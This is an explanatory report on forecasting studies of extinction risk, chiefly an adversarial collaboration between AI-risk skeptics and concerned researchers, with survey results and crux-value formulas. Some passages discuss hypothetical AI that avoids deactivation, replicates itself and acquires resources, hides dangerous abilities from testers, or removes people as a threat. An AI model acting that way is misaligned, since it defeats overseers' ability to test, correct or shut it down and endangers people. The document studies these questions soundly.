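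The institute's survey of the public suggests that how people put numbers on small risks can change their forecasts enormously. Several hundred people, recruited online, gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% from any cause. The institute later showed the same group eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for answers in odds. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause, almost six orders of magnitude lower.

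AI's share of the total changed little, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. The model predicts this if the new format changed how everyone used small numbers but not their opinions. The result also suggests that comparisons between risks may remain valid despite problems that make the absolute levels almost meaningless, at least for the public.

Because the second survey changed both the format and the examples, it is hard to know which change caused the drop. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about this. In a later version, the institute removed the lowest example probability, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. As Karger points out, they may have been badly calibrated, or they may just have meant that the risk was very low.

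The institute's employee expected the effect to be weaker among practised forecasters, but a reader replied that it could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the employee would be right, but every extinction figure from the tournament would still depend on the answer format. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

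### Whether accuracy shows whose level to trust

If one outlook or habit affects all of a person's forecasts, a mistake in it will affect them all. It would therefore help to know whether people with generally high or generally low forecasts are more accurate.

In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower risks from every source. Since people who gave higher forecasts for one risk tended to do so for others, this is closer to one finding than to several. Among superforecasters, the difference was much smaller for catastrophe than for extinction. The top fifth by intersubjective accuracy had a median for AI extinction less than a quarter of that for all superforecasters, but for AI catastrophe they gave 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% for AI catastrophe,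 compared with 12% for all AI experts.

According to Hadshar, there is evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-run questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-run questions. People may also score badly because they assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which would lower their scores even if they were right about AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with unusually low forecasts should also score badly, yet the top-scoring superforecasters gave forecasts well below their group's median. Knowing one another's views may have helped them.

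Results on real events are more direct evidence, but they don't favour either side much. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that projected no change, or one that extended the current trend.

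Those short-run questions were unlikely to settle the matter, because the institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third gave similar median forecasts on them. Forecasts of rare events also take a long time to test. The median forecasts for AI extinction were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If two people gave those probabilities to each of many independent events, about 112 events in a row would have to fail to happen before the evidence favoured the lower forecaster by 20 to one.

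Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. On four benchmarks, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts were just more inclined to expect change, which would explain both results.

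In biology, too, AI's progress has to be judged separately from the harm it might cause. AI matched top virologists on a test years earlier than most forecasters expected, and by 2026 the leading models scored far above expert virologists on it. Yet the models of mid-2025 gave novices in the laboratory trial no measurable benefit. Superforecasters had expected 16% of the AI group to succeed, and virologists had expected 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%, so superforecasters were much closer, though with such small groups the difference could be due to chance. The 15 people who forecast the trial best gave a 0.18% risk of a major outbreak, only a little below the overall median of 0.3%.

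## What the follow-up study found about disagreement over AI

When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, some readers tried to explain why superforecasters and AI experts had failed to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had probably never heard the arguments about extinction risk from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and admitted to having been unprepared to argue that people were underrating AI.

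The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested this objection in a study. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, considers four explanations for the gap: the two sides hadn't understood each other, they had different expectations for the period up to 2030, they had different expectations for the longer run, or they disagreed about matters much broader than AI. The institute released the findings in March 2024 with a forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

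### Two groups picked for disagreeing

The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to forecast more than 10%. It found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

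The study lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics began with a reading list on existential risk from AI, and most attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of a larger question. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

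The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The tournament used a different definition, under which a fall to 4,000 people would count even if the population later recovered, but a million years with 900,000 people would not. Because the definitions differ and the institute chose participants for their extreme views, comparing these forecasts with the 2022 medians can't show whether opinion was changing.

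The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and their mean fell slightly even though their median rose. One skeptic said there was "frankly very little in the way of logic" behind a final revision.

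Leaving out one corrected typo, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, which is not an especially low share. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, and about 34% reported updating their beliefs, while another 41% said it was complicated. But most of the changes in the follow-up study were small, and hardly any came from one side's arguments persuading the other.

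### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics could also explain the concerned side's case that AI progress is fast, that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is technically hard, and that competition discourages caution.

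However, the skeptics seem to have missed one of the concerned side's arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that this point came first on the concerned side's own list but was absent from the skeptics' version of it. The omission is serious because the skeptics' main argument uses the same reasoning in reverse. They multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction and get a small chance of extinction, while the concerned side multiplies the probabilities of the steps to survival and gets a small chance of survival.

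Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against shallow engagement as the explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Participants spent eighty hours on one topic, which addresses Alexander's complaint about time, and the way they were recruited addresses McCluskey's complaint about expertise. However, a superforecaster whom the 2022 arguments had convinced of a high risk couldn't have joined the study as a skeptic, so its skeptics were probably harder than average to persuade.

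### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four in-depth questions, with some overlap between the two sets. For each crux $C$, participants forecast its probability and the probability of existential catastrophe, $U$, if $C$ happened.

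A useful crux has to have a real chance of happening and has to change the forecast when it does. The study's measure of this builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the distance of a new forecast $p$ from an old one $q$:

$$KL(p,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The value of information is the average distance that a person expects their forecast to move once they know the answer:

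$$VOI = P(C)\,KL\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }C)\,KL\big(P(U|\text{not }C),P(U)\big).$$

A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event, the crux, happening by 2030 at 20%. Their catastrophe forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, since $0.2 \times 6.2 + 0.8 \times 29.7 = 25$. The distances of the two updated forecasts from the original are about 0.054 and 0.0025, and their probability-weighted average gives a value of information of about 0.0127. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.244, so the crux has about 5% of the value of certainty.

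Rosenberg and colleagues found that each person's own most informative question was, at the median, 5.3% as informative as a crystal ball for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. Questions chosen for a whole group were less informative. The best one for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030, at 1.15% for the median skeptic. The best one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their forecasts, at 2.43%. Both groups would therefore learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less because participants would defer to such people than because they would assume those people had seen good new evidence.

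Some popular topics had zero value as cruxes for the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average 4% until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. A crux has zero value when its outcome would not change a person's forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the study's data package, a participant gave a 15% chance to a scenario of destructive AI-enabled cyberattacks but would have forecast a 3% risk of catastrophe whether or not it happened.

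### What would bring the two sides together

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether an answer would bring two people closer. It defines the disagreement between forecasts $a$ and $b$ as $D(a,b) = KL(a,b) + KL(b,a)$, and subtracts the disagreement expected after the answer from the disagreement now:

$$VOD = D_{\text{now}} - \big[\bar{P}(C)\,D_{C} + (1-\bar{P}(C))\,D_{\text{not }C}\big].$$

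Here $\bar{P}(C)$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less.

The best crux on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. One of the two versions of this question was the most helpful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

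Take the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe: now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Existential catastrophe: if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Existential catastrophe: if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

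The compromise probability of the finding is 22.2%, and the formula gives a 5.35% fall in expected disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap would narrow by about 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48, apparently by applying the 5.35% to the gap itself. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the gap would narrow by closer to one point.

Even that point depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Before the answer is known, a coherent forecaster must expect their own forecast to stay the same on average. Using Yael's 31.5% probability for the finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. It shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which makes the compromise probability lower than Yael's. The convergence would also come mostly from Yael being reassured if the finding did not occur, since the finding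 itself would widen the gap between them.

Other participants would react quite differently. A skeptic called Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% if METR found the abilities. Ume, on the concerned side, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system capable of all this would hide it from its testers, so a system that showed its abilities would probably be safe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post also found the wording unclear. The reader was unsure what avoiding deactivation required, and thought it might take a team of engineers for models built for specialised hardware.

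Learning whether the researchers had become less worried would be very informative to the concerned group, but it would probably widen the gap between the groups. Both groups thought it more likely that the researchers would not become less worried. In that case, the concerned participants would become more worried, while most skeptics would not change their views, since seven of the nine who answered that question would ignore the result.

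Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations about 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. They point out that the skeptics' low forecasts limited how much they could expect to change their minds, since someone who forecasts 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later forecasting 1% or higher. They also concede that better cruxes may exist. They didn't ask how people would react if several cruxes happened together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap that might close.

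### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer on some longer-run questions. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. They also gave similar chances to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

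| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| A bad outcome from the wider set: before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same: 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same: 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

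Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the forecasts of no bad outcome from 100% to get thousand-year totals of 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics' forecasts for the three periods add up to 39.6%. This sum can differ from the total because medians don't have to add up, as in the tournament, and because a bad outcome in two periods would count twice. The groups may therefore be even closer than 30% and 40%. However, no one has a record of forecasting to 3023, and the totals combine very different outcomes, such as a miserable population and an extinct one.

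Much of the dispute is about timing. The skeptics expected a long delay between AI that beats humans at most mental work and AI that runs the world. They argued that the last few tasks would be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might hold back from deploying AI. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Three skeptics thought AI would never displace humans.

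The disagreement was only partly about when advanced AI would arrive. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median forecast of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed general AI by 2070. In the 2023 study, the sides also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a tiny share of all possible goals would require killing everyone. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI reason to take resources people need, or to remove people as a threat.

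The groups' disagreement extends beyond whether a few people would survive a catastrophe. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the ratio between their forecasts fell from 250 to 32, but the gap grew from about 25 to 31 percentage points.

### Different ideas of what needs proof

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the underlying disagreement is about evidence. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed over which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves, given that the arrival of humans had driven so many large mammals extinct. The skeptics also trusted historical base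 rates more, while the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary were not sure that this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, in which case it could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their usual habits, because the historical record can't provide the argument. The first reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

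The study can't settle whether differing worldviews explain the disagreement, because its evidence for them consists mostly of what participants wrote and said about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues want to see whether the same people would divide the same way in other debates. Until someone tests that, the worldview explanation is plausible but largely a description of the disagreement.

### A narrow check on coherence

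The study did check whether each participant's conditional forecasts obeyed the rules of probability. A person's three answers about a crux imply a fourth:

$$P(U|\text{not }C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U|C)}{1-P(C)}.$$

If this comes out negative, the answers contradict each other. Someone who forecasts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also give a crux a 5% chance and say it would raise their forecast to 5%, because that scenario alone contributes a 0.25% chance.

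Six of 647 sets of answers failed the test, and the researchers discarded them. They also dropped seven sets that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen, which they took to be mistakes. That is a low failure rate, but participants whose answers clashed had a chance to revise them first, so the six are the sets that stayed incoherent. The test is also easy to pass, because a crux that lowers a person's forecast or leaves it unchanged can never produce a negative number.

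More importantly for the tournament's totals, every set concerned only existential catastrophe from AI. The check never compared forecasts for AI with those for nuclear weapons or pathogens, or any of these forecasts with a total. A participant could pass it on every crux and still give a total risk lower than their own forecast for AI.

### How far to trust the answers

Because each side had only 11 people, chance affected the rankings of cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants many times to see which rankings were stable. The concerned group's top questions kept their rankings. Among the skeptics, the leading question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, and the order of the weaker ones was mostly due to chance.

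The answers could also change with more thought. One crux asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, which implied that the disasters would slightly lower the risk. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

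Participants may not have known how they would react to real events. The concerned group generally expected new AI policies to change their forecasts only modestly, yet several of them gave political attention to AI as their main reason for becoming less worried during the study. Rosenberg and colleagues list this inconsistency among the study's limitations and say there is little evidence on whether anyone makes conditional forecasts well. Most of the study's crux questions resolve by 2030, which will show whose short-run expectations were better. The researchers leave open how much that should count in judging forecasts for 2100.
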